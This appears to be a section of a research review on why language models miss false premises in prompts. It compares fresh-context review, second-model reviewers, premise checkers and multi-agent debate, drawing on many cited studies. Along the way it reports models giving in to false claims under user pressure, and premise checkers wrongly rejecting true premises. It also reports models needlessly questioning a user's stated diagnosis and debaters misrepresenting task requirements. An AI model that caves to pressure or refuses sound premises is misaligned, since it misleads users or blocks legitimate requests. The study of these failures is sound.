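*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) applies the inequality to systems in which several model calls exchange messages. If Y is the correct answer, C the full context and M the messages produced from it, then I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M). The paper's proof is that anyone with the full context could write the same messages and answer from them, so the best possible answer from the context is at least as good as the best from the messages. Giving one model the roles of author, critic and judge therefore adds no evidence about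 the contract date if all three work from the same prompt.

These roles could still make better use of the evidence they have. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) points out that the result assumes "perfect context utilization", meaning that a model extracts as much from a long context as from a short one, but real models extract less. When Tran and Kiela heavily corrupted the context by masking or replacing parts of it, the multi-role system overtook the single model. Experiments are needed to determine whether separate roles help when the prompt is intact and both systems get the same amount of computation.

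New evidence removes the limit. *PACE* (2026) mentions external tools and dividing contexts between agents as ways around it. A critic who can read the signed contract has information about the date that the author lacks. A different model also has different weights, which might contain information about whether an obscure tax law doctrine exists, but probably nothing about a private contract.

Exchanging messages can also lose evidence. *The Reasoning Trap* (Shin, 2026) shows that if each round of a debate depends only on the previous round's output, information about the original evidence can't increase from one round to the next and may fall. This limit doesn't apply when participants can reread the evidence, as they can when everyone keeps the original prompt.

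### Reading from left to right

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and updates the list in a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings information from other tokens into each token's list. The model scores how relevant each of the other tokens is, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average the tokens' information.

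Models that generate text restrict this process. As Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain, the model sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, which gives it a weight of zero. The hidden state *h* at position *t* therefore depends only on the tokens *x* up to that position:

*h*ₜ = *f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ)

Because the model reads from left to right, it encodes "10%" in the library puzzle before it has read "20%", and nothing later in the prompt can change that encoding. But when it reaches "20%", it can attend to "10%" and compare the two, so the contradiction is available from then on.

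The delay can still reduce accuracy. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, gave 21 models with up to 9 billion parameters multiple-choice questions about a passage. The models averaged 69.3% when the passage came first and 54.5% when it came after the question and options, which was about the same as with no passage. They could repeat the options accurately in both orders, so losing track of the options doesn't explain the lower score. When Ok and Lee put the passage first but blocked attention from the options to the passage, accuracy dropped to 42.5%.

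They also tested models that read a prompt in both directions. Flan-T5 models, which do this before writing an answer, lost only 2.3 points when the passage came last. Ok and Lee report almost no loss for BERT and similar models, but those models answered only 21% to 24% of four-option questions correctly, no better than guessing, so they had little accuracy to lose. The Flan-T5 result is therefore better evidence that reading direction matters.

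Repeating text helps because the second copy can attend to everything in the first. When Ok and Lee repeated the options after the passage, accuracy rose from 54.5% to 62.8%, closing more than half of the gap to the score with the passage first. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025), repeating the whole prompt significantly improved the results of models answering without reasoning in 47 of 70 tests and made none significantly worse. The largest gains came on artificial tasks, such as finding the 25th name in a list of 50, where Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21% to 97%. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help, so the gains came from the repeated content.

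When the same models reasoned step by step, repetition helped in five tests, hurt in one and made no significant difference in 22. Leviathan and colleagues expected this, because written reasoning often begins by restating parts of the prompt. Ok and Lee found that reasoning shrank the effect of order from 14.7 points to 7.5. But accuracy was lower with reasoning in both orders, and Ok and Lee scored the reasoned answers differently, so the smaller gap doesn't prove that reasoning recovered the lost information. For a Gemini model, the gap fell from 11.8 points to 2.0.

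Repeating a long document takes a lot of extra computation. *PARTREP* (Widjaja, Kim and colleagues, 2026) kept most of the benefit by repeating only the tokens that were hardest for the model to predict. This might suit false premises, since "Chemistry" is presumably less predictable than "Physics" after "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in". But these studies measured ordinary accuracy, so we don't know how much repetition improves the detection of false premises. If the effect carries over, users who paste in a contract would do better to put it before their claim about its end date.

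### What a single pass can compute

In a single pass, a language model processes text through a fixed number of layers. A longer prompt gives the model more to process in parallel but no more sequential steps, so it may miss a contradiction that emerges only from a chain of inferences.

Suppose a prompt contains a staff handbook under which contractors need a visitor's badge, anyone with a visitor's badge needs an escort, and anyone who needs an escort can't hold a key. The prompt also describes Ana as a contractor who holds a key. Each sentence looks plausible, and the model can find the contradiction only by applying the rules in sequence. Finding one in a long handbook could require hundreds of such steps.

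Checking whether rules and facts of this kind are consistent is called Horn-clause satisfiability. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) lists it among the problems a model probably can't solve in general without intermediate steps. A single pass can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve however long the input is. Horn-clause satisfiability is among the hardest problems in P, the class of problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as a power of the input length, such as its square. If P is larger than TC⁰, as most researchers believe, a single-pass model will get some sets of rules wrong, whatever its weights. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has proved that the two classes differ.

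Written reasoning removes this limit in principle. Each new token goes through all the layers again and can build on earlier results in the context, so the model could work through the handbook one rule at a time. But Merrill and Sabharwal show that the model gains little if the number of reasoning steps grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length. If the number of steps can grow as any power of that length, a model can solve exactly the problems in P, including Horn-clause satisfiability. Repeating the prompt has no such effect, because the longer text still goes through the same number of layers.

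These results concern idealised models and show only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. They also concern the hardest cases as inputs grow. The library puzzle only requires comparing two figures, so the limits of a single pass don't explain why models miss its contradiction. But rules that allow alternatives, such as "Ana or Ben holds the key", can create consistency problems that no known method solves efficiently in every case. That limit applies to all computers, so splitting the work between contexts wouldn't remove it.

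### Early commitment

Suppose a user asks whether 7,387 is a prime number. It isn't, because it equals 83 × 89, but finding those factors takes many steps. If a model begins with "Yes", it has answered before checking, and any explanation consistent with that answer has to be wrong.

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) described this problem in an earlier generation of models. These models often gave the answer before the explanation, as people do, and the answer then stayed in the context and influenced what followed. A false premise can have the same effect. An answer that begins "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in" will most likely continue with a year.

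*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examines the moment when a model writes the word that settles its answer. Sometimes the model gave the correct answer substantial probability at that moment but wrote a wrong one. Identifying these cases requires already knowing the correct answer, so the method can help explain such errors but can't warn a user about them.

Madiraju tested how hard it is to recover from a wrong step already in the context. Madiraju gave a small Gemma model worked reasoning about a maths problem, with an intermediate value either deleted or replaced with a wrong one. When the change came late in the reasoning, the model reached the right answer in 97.9% of cases after a deletion but only 34.5% after a replacement. Across the test, the model flagged about a third of the wrong values, although it could have checked all of them against the problem.

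Reasoning before answering makes a model less likely to commit to a verdict early, because it can do the calculation first. It doesn't remove the problem, since a wrong step in the reasoning also becomes part of the context. The model can still write that the step was wrong instead of continuing from it, and the reasoning models that Fan and colleagues studied often revised their interpretation of a problem. Repeating the prompt may improve the first words of an answer, but it can't remove a mistake that the model has already written.

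An instruction can also make a model commit to a judgment early. Madiraju told the small Gemma model to label each question "ANSWER", "ASK" or "REJECT" before responding. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61% to 39%, and it correctly rejected only 5% of contradictory questions, down from 30%. This may be because the model had to choose a label before working through the problem. Asking for the label at the end would test this explanation.

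### Can a context question its own frame?

These limits may seem to support a much stronger claim, that a model can't question the frame its context provides. The argument has three premises:

1. Everything the model writes depends on its context and its weights.
2. The context presents the false premise as given.
3. A process that depends on a text can't reach a verdict against that text.

The first premise is true and the second holds for many prompts, but the third is false. A spellchecker depends on the text it checks and still finds errors in it. A language model can likewise compare two parts of a prompt, or compare the prompt with what it learned in training.

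Contrary to the claim, models do detect false premises in practice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected most of the nonsense questions in BullshitBench, and Davide and Collovà found that even Minerva usually gave the right answer when the prompt stated a falsehood openly.

The four small models that Pandey and colleagues compared all worked within a single context, yet some gave confident false answers far more often than others, so the single context can't explain the difference.

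The philosopher Erik Larson makes the opposite complaint in *Premises, Problems, and the Conversational Blind Spot of Language Models*. He distinguishes between asking whether to accept a claim and asking what follows if it is true, and argues that models often return to the first question after the conversation has moved on to the second. For example, when a user says that a biopsy confirmed a skin cancer and wants to discuss treatment, the model may ask whether there really was a diagnosis. A model that does this is questioning its frame when it shouldn't. Larson offers no measurements, so his essay doesn't show how common this is.

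The evidence supports a weaker version of the claim, that the frame influences how a model examines it. A one-word label changed how often GPT-5.5 chose a wrong option. The hidden states that Wagner examined held some information about false presuppositions that the models' verdicts didn't reflect. These are limits of processing, and how much they matter depends on the model, the wording and the amount of reasoning. A fresh context might help by removing the model's earlier output.

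The only absolute limit is the one in the contract example. If the prompt would be the same whether or not its premise is true, and the model has learned nothing relevant, it can't judge whether the premise is true better than chance. A human lawyer who had only the user's sentence couldn't either, though both could ask for the contract.

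## Does a fresh context catch what the first one missed?

The data processing inequality implies that starting a new session gives the same model no new evidence about a premise. A new session can help only if something in the original conversation kept the model from using the evidence it already had.

### What a fresh context removes and what it keeps

Suppose a museum asks a model to write a wall label about Einstein and wrongly says he won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The model's label repeats the mistake. If the museum asks for a check in the same conversation, the model rereads the request, its label and anything said in between. In a fresh context, it might read only the label.

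A fresh context leaves out the model's earlier statements, so nothing it has written commits it to the chemistry prize. The label appears in the user's message instead of the model's own turn, so it reads like someone else's text. The context is also usually much shorter. Song (2026) estimates in *Cross-Context Review* that a review session takes about 5,000 tokens, while the conversation that produced the work often takes more than 50,000.

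The weights stay the same, so a model that learned something false in training will repeat it in the new session. The user may also paste the original request, with its false premise, into the new context.

### The reviewer's dilemma

A reviewer has to read the request to judge it, but reading it means inheriting its framing. The severity of this problem depends on whether the false premise ends up in the output and on what evidence would expose it.

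| False premise and output | Reviewer reads only the output | Reviewer also reads the request |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein's chemistry prize, repeated in a museum label | Can catch it from general knowledge | Can catch it, but sees the false claim twice |
| Two different shares for the library's German books, with the answer "20 Spanish books" | Cannot catch it, because the shares are not in the answer | Can compare the two shares |
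| A wrong end date, copied into a notice of termination | Has no evidence about the date | Still has no evidence, although the two dates agree |
| A campaign credited with a seasonal rise in sales, with a plan for spending more on it | Can question the plan if it states this assumption | Can question the assumption, but reads the framing that misled the first context |

Leaving out the request may help with the museum label. The request assumed the chemistry prize, while the label asserts it, and Minerva made far fewer errors when a prompt stated a falsehood openly. For the library puzzle, leaving it out hides the only evidence. The contract case is worse, because a reviewer might take the matching dates as confirmation when the model had copied one from the other.

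Withholding the request can also cause false challenges. A reviewer who doesn't know that the museum asked for 40 words may object that the label leaves out most of Einstein's work.

### What holds a wrong answer in place

Earlier turns in a conversation can make a model keep giving an answer that it would not give in a new session. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) tested this with seven open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 questions from each of two multiple-choice tests, one about common misconceptions and a harder one about academic subjects. A simulated user argued for a wrong option over several turns, from mild suggestion to strong insistence, and then asked the model to ignore those arguments and answer factually.

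Asking the model to ignore the pressure worked for some models and not for others. On the misconceptions test, the smallest model gave the wrong option a probability of 17% in a clean conversation, 90% after the pressure and 67% after the request to ignore it. A 7-billion-parameter model from the same family went from 10% to 93% and back to 11%. But on the harder test, the larger model stayed at 34% after the request, compared with 8% in a clean conversation.

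Shnaidman then compared several remedies by counting how many of the 14 combinations of model and test returned to their clean behaviour by a strict standard. Asking the model to ignore the pressure, having the user admit the mistake, and adding a system instruction each restored two. Telling the model to verify its answer restored three. Replacing the conversation with a neutral summary restored 11, and deleting it restored all 14. Deleting the conversation was almost certain to work because it leaves nearly the same prompt as the clean one. It is more informative that instructions restored so few combinations while the old text remained.

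Deleting only some of the pressure from the conversation also left some influence. In five combinations with large effects, the wrong option had an average of 46 points of extra probability with the full conversation, 28 points when only the mildest pressure remained, and essentially none when all of it was gone. A request that mentions a false premise once is at least as mild, so it could still influence a reviewer who reads it. The effect would probably be smaller, since including a false claim in the context had much less effect than a user arguing for it.

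Adding a passage of trusted evidence raised accuracy from 37% to 93%, even with the whole conversation still in place. Shnaidman built these passages from the tests' correct answers, so the result mainly shows that models use the right answer when they receive it. It still suggests that a user with a signed contract should paste it in, whether or not they also start a new session.

Shnaidman's conversations contained both the user's arguments and the model's replies, so we cannot tell from them whether the arguments or the replies kept the error in place. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, came closer to separating the two by editing the conversation after the error. They used only facts that a model had stated correctly under two wordings of a question. A simulated user then contradicted the model in up to four increasingly forceful messages. The researchers saved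 the conversation at the point where the model first adopted the false answer, so that they could continue it from there in different ways.

The results varied widely between the eight small models run locally. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters adopted the falsehood for 300 of 313 facts. When asked again about those 300, it gave the right answer for 8% in the same conversation and 89% in a fresh context. Qwen 3.5 with 4 billion parameters gave the right answer 93% of the time in the same conversation and 97% in a fresh context. A distilled DeepSeek model was graded correct in all 62 cases in the same conversation and in 54 in a fresh context, though at least three of the eight failures contained the right answer in a form that the automatic grader rejected.

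These comparisons changed both the wording of the final question and the conversation before it. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the final question the same and edited only the earlier conversation. The table shows how often Llama 3.2 answered correctly in 46 cases. The researchers later reran part of the experiment with a corrected technical set-up.

| What remained of the conversation | Correct, first run | Correct, rerun |
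|---|---|---|
| Everything | 7 | 16 |
| Everything, with the user's last challenge replaced by neutral text | 9 | not tested |
| Everything except the last challenge and the model's false answer | 20 | not tested |
| The original question and the model's first, correct answer | 23 | 32 |
| The original question and a neutral acknowledgement | not tested | 42 |
| Nothing | 42 | 41 |

Making the user's last message neutral barely helped while the model's false answer remained, but deleting both made correct answers much more common. This suggests that the model's own answer did more than the user's last message to sustain the error.

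Keeping a correct answer in the conversation seemed to do worse than keeping nothing, which is harder to explain. The final question told the model to disregard any prior claims, and the only one was its own correct answer, so it may have taken the instruction as a hint to change that answer. The difference in the rerun could also be chance. Only the gap between the full conversation and the neutral acknowledgement remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The same 46 cases also gave 7 correct answers in one run and 16 in the other, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

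When models failed to recover, they usually hedged or declined to answer rather than repeating the false claim. Across the five models in the first run, 58 of 126 answers with the full conversation were not correct. The model hedged or declined to answer in 36 of these and clearly repeated the false claim in only 20.

Larger models gained nothing overall from a fresh context. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj also tested six models through online services. These models adopted the falsehood for only 4% to 22% of the facts they knew. In the 87 cases where they did, they gave the right answer 79 times in the same conversation and 75 times in a fresh one.

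The researchers then turned the fresh context into an automatic safeguard. Whenever a model changed its answer during a conversation, the safeguard asked it the original question in two new contexts, with two different wordings. If the two answers agreed, the safeguard used the result; otherwise the model abstained. In 200 cases where the user had pushed a false claim, this removed the only two lasting errors. In 200 cases where the user's correction was true, the number of correct final answers fell from 163 to zero.

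Starting a fresh context failed as a safeguard because the discarded conversation contained the evidence for the correction. The model could not tell from the fresh context whether it had discarded a misleading claim or a useful one.

### Does it matter whose error it is?

A fresh context also changes who appears to have made a mistake. Tsui (2025) measured the effect of this in *Self-Correction Bench* by placing identical errors in two positions. In one version, the user's message contained a question followed by a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and the model replied. In the other, the wrong answer began the model's own reply, which the model then continued.

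Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as the share of the model's correcting ability that disappears when the error seems to be its own:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when an error seems to be its own rather than the user's, so a fall from 80% to 20% is a blind spot of 75%. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the average was 64.5%, on errors ranging from mistakes in trivial sums to faulty steps in longer solutions. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%. Reasoning models had small blind spots or did slightly better with errors in their own replies than with the user's.

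Part of the effect comes from the experiment's design. Models rarely contradict themselves in the middle of a reply, and the training data that Tsui examined for ordinary models contained almost no examples of it. When the error is in the user's message, the model starts a new reply, which is a natural place to object. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the effect of who wrote the error from the effect of where it appears.

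The figure also doesn't estimate how often a fresh context would catch a model's real mistakes. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as coming from the user. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, and may have lacked the knowledge to catch many of the others.

Methods other than starting a new session can also reduce the blind spot. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3% on average, without any training. Training a small Llama model further on 5,306 examples that included self-correction reduced it by 76%. Tsui suggests that systems of several models may benefit because each receives the others' mistakes as outside input.

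The blind spot only partly explains why models miss false premises. Models are better at correcting errors in the user's message than in their own output, yet they often accept a false premise in the user's message. The blind spot can explain why a model doesn't abandon the premise once it has built an answer on it. Asking for a review in the same conversation is a different case, because the model starts a new reply and has an explicit instruction to look for mistakes.

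### Reviewing finished work in a new session

Song compared reviews in the same session with reviews in a fresh one. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Five errors were then planted in each, 150 in total. For example, one script credited OpenAI with a technical standard that Anthropic had created, and one function counted Saturdays as business days. The same model reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions.

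Recall is the detection rate for the planted errors, and the F1 score combines it with precision:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if both are high. Song calculated all three measures for each review and then averaged them.

| What the reviewer had | Session | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the work | Fresh | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| The whole conversation | Same | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
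| The original request and the work | Fresh | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| The whole conversation and a first review | Same | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The fresh review and the ordinary same-session review each found an average of 1.4 of the five planted errors. The fresh review scored slightly higher because it reported fewer other problems. Song counted only planted errors as correct, so some of those other problems may have been real.

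The fresh review's advantage is statistically robust only over a second look in the same session (*p* = 0.004 after correction for three comparisons). Its lead over a single same-session review could easily be chance (*p* = 0.26), and its lead over a fresh review with the request falls just short of the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.057).

An earlier version of the paper made stronger claims for the fresh review. Song later excluded one of the three same-session review runs as unreliable, because 92% of its error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. That run had a low score, and including it would have made all three of the fresh review's advantages significant. Song also withdrew a claim that the fresh review had come first in every run, because it had done so only in the first run.

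Even the robust result may have a cause other than the session. In a later paper, Song published the prompt for the second look, which asks the model to focus on parts it had not pointed out before. A model that followed this instruction might leave out errors it had already reported, which would lower its score. Song did not record which prompts these sessions received. The fresh reviews were also mostly in English and the same-session reviews in Korean. The program that matched findings to planted errors relied on Korean descriptions of those errors, so it may have undercounted what the fresh reviews found.

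Song is the sole author, and the work has not been peer reviewed. A more basic limitation for false premises is that the errors were planted in the outputs, not in the requests. Reviewers who read the request therefore saw a sound description of the task, so their lower score is not evidence that reviewers inherit a false framing. The same-session reviewer also had an advantage, because its conversation contained no reasoning that led to the planted errors. It may be harder for a model to correct a false premise after building on it for several replies.

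### A different model as the reviewer

A second model has different weights, which may encode information that the first model's don't. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) gave the same 30 pieces of work to GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1, at 32.3% with the original request and 32.1% without it, but neither score was significantly above the 28.6% that Claude had reached in a fresh session.

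The two models noticed partly different errors. In the first run, one fresh Claude review found 56 of the 150 planted errors and one GPT-5.4 review found 64. Only 35 errors were found by both, so together the two reviews found 85, or 56.7%. Two fresh Claude reviews together found 64, or 42.7%. The difference is significant, but it might reflect GPT-5.4's greater ability more than its independence from Claude. On the 29 pieces of work where all the reviews succeeded, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, which is not a significant difference.

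The headline figure also comes from a favourable run. Across all combinations of runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, while pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%. Song repeated the comparison using published results from another benchmark, with older models. There, the mixed pair found only 0.5 percentage points more of the errors, which could easily be chance.

Withholding the request had little effect. It raised F1 by 3.0 points for Gemini Flash and 2.2 for Gemini Pro, and lowered it by 0.2 for GPT-5.4. Song did not test these differences for significance, and part of Flash's gain depends on how one counts failed sessions.

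A reviewer whose knowledge differs from the original model's can also raise false challenges. Among 1,995 findings that matched no planted error, Song's keyword search identified 187 that seemed to come from gaps in the reviewer's training. In 136 of these, the reviewer said that a feature or tool connected with the original model didn't exist. Song didn't check this classification by hand, but the mistake is a natural one for a model whose training ended before the tool appeared. The same reviewer might reject a true premise about a recent event.

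*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026), a pilot study of 100 olympiad mathematics problems with numerical answers, focuses mainly on false challenges. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved each problem once and got 52 right. In a separate call, a reviewer read the problem and the end of the solution, then accepted or rejected it. After a rejection, the first model received the criticism and could revise its answer.

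| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Correct after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52 of 100 |
| The same model | 41 of 48 | 18 of 52 | 58 of 100 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 of 48 | 1 of 52 | 64 of 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 48 | 0 of 52 | 52 of 100 |

When the model reviewed its own solutions in a fresh context, it rejected 85% of the wrong answers but also 35% of the correct ones. If only one answer in 20 were wrong, about 11% of the answers it rejected at these rates would be wrong, compared with about 61% for gpt-oss-20b, although the second figure rests on a single wrong rejection.

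The wrong rejections did little damage because the first model usually ignored them. It returned the same correct answer in 15 of the 18 cases and switched to a wrong answer in the other three. But a user who cannot solve the problem may accept the reviewer's objection.

The improvement from gpt-oss-20b's review was statistically significant and the one from self-review was not, but the difference between the two final scores could be chance. gpt-oss-20b came from a different company and may also have been better at these problems, so the comparison can't separate a reviewer's independence from its ability. About 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews were unreadable, and Tanveer counted them as acceptances, which lowers both of its rejection rates. The study didn't test review in the original session, so it can't show whether the fresh context made the self-reviewer so critical. It does show that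 removing the conversation doesn't guarantee good judgement about which answers to challenge.

### Checking one claim at a time

An older method avoids part of the reviewer's dilemma by giving the checker neither the request nor the whole answer. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), the model drafts an answer, writes questions that would check its facts, answers those questions separately, and then revises the draft. In the "factored" version, the model answers the questions in calls that don't include the draft, so it cannot repeat what the draft said. Models typically got the same facts right more often when answering these individual questions than when writing the longer draft.

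The method depends on how the model words its questions. For the museum label, a useful question would be "Which Nobel Prize did Einstein win?" It doesn't mention chemistry, and most models can answer it in a fresh context. Asking "In which year did Einstein win the Nobel Prize in Chemistry?" would carry the false premise into the new context.

The same steps could apply to a request as well as a draft. One call would list what the request takes for granted and write a neutral question about each item, and separate calls would answer the questions without seeing how the request frames them. But the first call would still read the request, and might overlook a premise because the request treats it as background. Chain-of-Verification checks the facts in a draft, so its results don't show how often a model would question the task itself.

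The model also answers the separate questions with the same weights that produced the draft. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that, without external data, the method may confirm a wrong answer, especially in specialised fields such as engineering. Agreement between the draft and the separate answers would then look like evidence that the draft is correct.

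## Do separate roles challenge the framing better than one model does?

In a fresh session, one model still decides alone whether anything is wrong. A multi-role protocol splits the work between agents, which are model calls with their own instructions and contexts, and explicitly tells at least one of them to object. Whether this exposes a false premise depends partly on what each agent reads.

### One false premise in four protocols

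Suppose a museum asks for a 40-word wall label about Einstein's Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

The best-known protocol is debate. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies and found no agreed definition. Its own definition requires at least two agents that can put forward opposing arguments over several rounds. In the standard version (described in *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking*, 2026), every agent first answers the request independently. In each later round, the agents read all the answers from the previous round and write new ones. A majority vote after the last round decides the result.

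Other debates have a judge. In *Exploring Health Misinformation Detection with Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), one agent receives evidence supporting a claim and another receives evidence against it. They make opening statements and reply to each other, then the judge either gives a verdict or asks for another round. This protocol needs a claim to debate. If the claim is that Einstein won the chemistry prize, one agent has to attack it, but something must have identified that premise as worth debating before the debate began.

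In an author-critic setup, one agent writes the label and another looks for faults in it. *MAVEN* (2026) prints the prompt for such a critic, called the Skeptic. The prompt contains the draft but not the original request, and instructs the Skeptic to ask for verification of key claims, point out contradictions and challenge core assumptions. Another model then answers the Skeptic's questions.

A devil's advocate opposes whatever answer the other agents favour. It usually reads both the request and the answer, and it has to object to something even when both are sound.

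A premise checker runs before the model that writes the answer. One call lists the request's premises, and other calls check them, sometimes against documents. The answering model then receives the verdicts.

| Protocol | How it could catch the chemistry prize | How the prize could get through |
|---|---|---|
| Debate with a vote | One agent says the prize was for physics and the others adopt the correction | Most agents write about chemistry and outvote the one that objected |
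| Debate with a judge | The agents debate whether Einstein won this prize | The agents debate which of two labels reads better |
| Author and critic | The critic asks for evidence of the prize | The critic asks which discovery won the chemistry prize |
| Devil's advocate | The advocate attacks the premise | The advocate attacks the label's tone |
| Premise checker | The first call lists the prize and the second finds that it was for physics | The first call overlooks the prize because the request treats it as background |

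### Testing a premise checker

The best direct evidence comes from *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026), which compared several premise checkers with a model that simply answers the question. The study tested Gemini 3 Flash and several open models of around 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions, including CREPE and *Cancer-Myth*, and measured performance on both sound and flawed questions.

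Gemini 3 Flash graded every response from 1 to 5. On a flawed question, 5 meant the response clearly identified the false presupposition and justified the objection. On a sound question, 5 meant the response did not try to correct anything. Across almost all settings, the methods that did better on flawed questions did worse on sound ones. Answering directly was best on sound questions and especially bad on flawed ones.

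To combine the two scores, Wang and colleagues needed to know how common false presuppositions are. They labelled 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with language models, and found false presuppositions in about 13%. They then calculated:

overall score = 0.13 × score on flawed questions + 0.87 × score on sound questions

With these weights, a checker that gains three points on flawed questions is worth using only if it loses less than 0.45 points on sound ones. None of the methods did this reliably, and direct answering performed best. A method that first asked whether the question contained a false presupposition, then used the verdict to write the answer, performed worst on all four sets.

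The researchers traced the problem to the step that checks each presupposition. They gave the checkers correct lists of presuppositions, so extraction failures couldn't affect the results. SynQA², one of the sets in the table, contains artificial questions about entities in a public database.

| Checker | *Cancer-Myth*: false ones rejected | *Cancer-Myth*: true ones not accepted | SynQA²: false ones rejected | SynQA²: true ones not accepted |
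|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no documents | 93% | 67% | 92% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, web search | 96% | 69% | 94% | 24% |
| Llama-3-8B, no documents | 97% | 78% | 96% | 77% |
| Llama-3-8B, four passages | 94% | 58% | 95% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no documents | 96% | 84% | 92% | 74% |

The checkers caught nearly every false presupposition, but mostly because they rejected whatever they couldn't confirm. More reasoning often made this worse. When Gemini had four passages for each SynQA² question, it accepted 68% of the true presuppositions without written reasoning and 53% with it.

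Even the system with the best of these results would raise many wrong objections in practice. If 13% of questions were flawed and each had one presupposition, Gemini with web search would have a precision of about 37% on SynQA². Real questions often have several presuppositions. If a sound question had three and Gemini's errors were independent, it would wrongly reject at least one of them 56% of the time.

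Checkers do not always flag premises this readily. Wagner also tested Qwen2.5-7B, asking it to rate whether premises were sound, and it gave nearly all of them high scores. The two studies used different questions and asked for the judgement differently, so a checker's bias may depend heavily on the wording of its prompt.

The overall score also depends on choices that a designer might not share. Based on a sample of 100 questions, the true share of flawed ones could be from about 8% to 21%, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it may be higher in medicine or law. Their formula treats a missed falsehood as no worse than an unnecessary correction of the same size. A clinic might reasonably accept more false alarms if an undetected misconception could lead a patient to refuse treatment.

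### The nearest test of debate

There seems to be no controlled comparison of a debate and a single model on the same false premises that also includes prompts with sound premises. BullshitBench lists single-agent and multi-agent versions of xAI's Grok 4.20, but this pair can't answer the question because running several agents normally takes more computation and the benchmark has no sound questions.

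Studies of teams can also use a looser standard than whether an agent challenges a false premise. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) plants a false claim with one agent and tests whether another adopts it. It counts an agent that ignores the claim the same as one that corrects it.

The closest evidence is *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025), which studies whether debate helps models find errors in another model's responses. One of its three tasks is to judge whether a model correctly classified a question as answerable. This requires much the same judgement as detecting a false premise, although the debaters know they are looking for a mistake.

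Chen and colleagues tested three kinds of debate with six pairs of different models. In competitive debate, each agent defends an assigned position and tries to persuade a judge. In consensus-seeking debate, the agents try to agree. In collaborative debate, which Chen and colleagues devised, each agent tries to supply evidence the other has missed.

The main measure was F2, a score that gives more weight to recall than the F1 score does:

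F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

In four of the six pairs, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the better of the two models working alone. Consensus-seeking debate was also worse on average. Only collaborative debate improved the average.

A detector can get a high F2 score by objecting often. If half the responses contain an error, a detector that flags every response scores 83%. A higher F2 therefore doesn't guarantee that a debate wrongly flags fewer sound answers.

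The two unsuccessful kinds of debate failed in different ways. Competitive debaters misrepresented the task's requirements and made overconfident claims. In consensus-seeking debates, a stronger model often gave up a correct judgement to agree with a weaker one. Chen and colleagues use game theory to explain why the competitive debates failed. If a debater benefits from winning whether or not its position is true, its messages may carry no information about the truth, in which case an ideal judge would ignore them.

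They also prove a ranking in which collaborative debate is at least as good as the other two. The ranking is lopsided because it compares the worst stable outcome of competitive debate with the best stable outcomes of the alternatives. It therefore shows that competition doesn't guarantee an improvement, but leaves open whether collaboration will produce one.

### When the majority misses the premise

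Most other evidence on debate is indirect because it comes from questions with sound premises. It shows how groups treat wrong answers, which matters here because an agent that detects a false premise may be the only one in its group that does.

The models in PCBench challenged an average of 26% of flawed problems when the prompt didn't warn them about flaws. Suppose three agents each have a 26% chance of challenging the chemistry prize, independently of one another. There is a 59% chance that at least one will object, but only a 17% chance that two or more will. A group that decides by majority vote would therefore be less likely to challenge the premise than a single agent.

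Passing every objection to the user would preserve the 59%, but also the false challenges. If each agent wrongly challenged 1% of sound requests, the group would challenge about 3% of them. If each wrongly challenged 57%, as Llama-3.1-8B did on CREPE when told to look for false assumptions, the group would challenge 92%.

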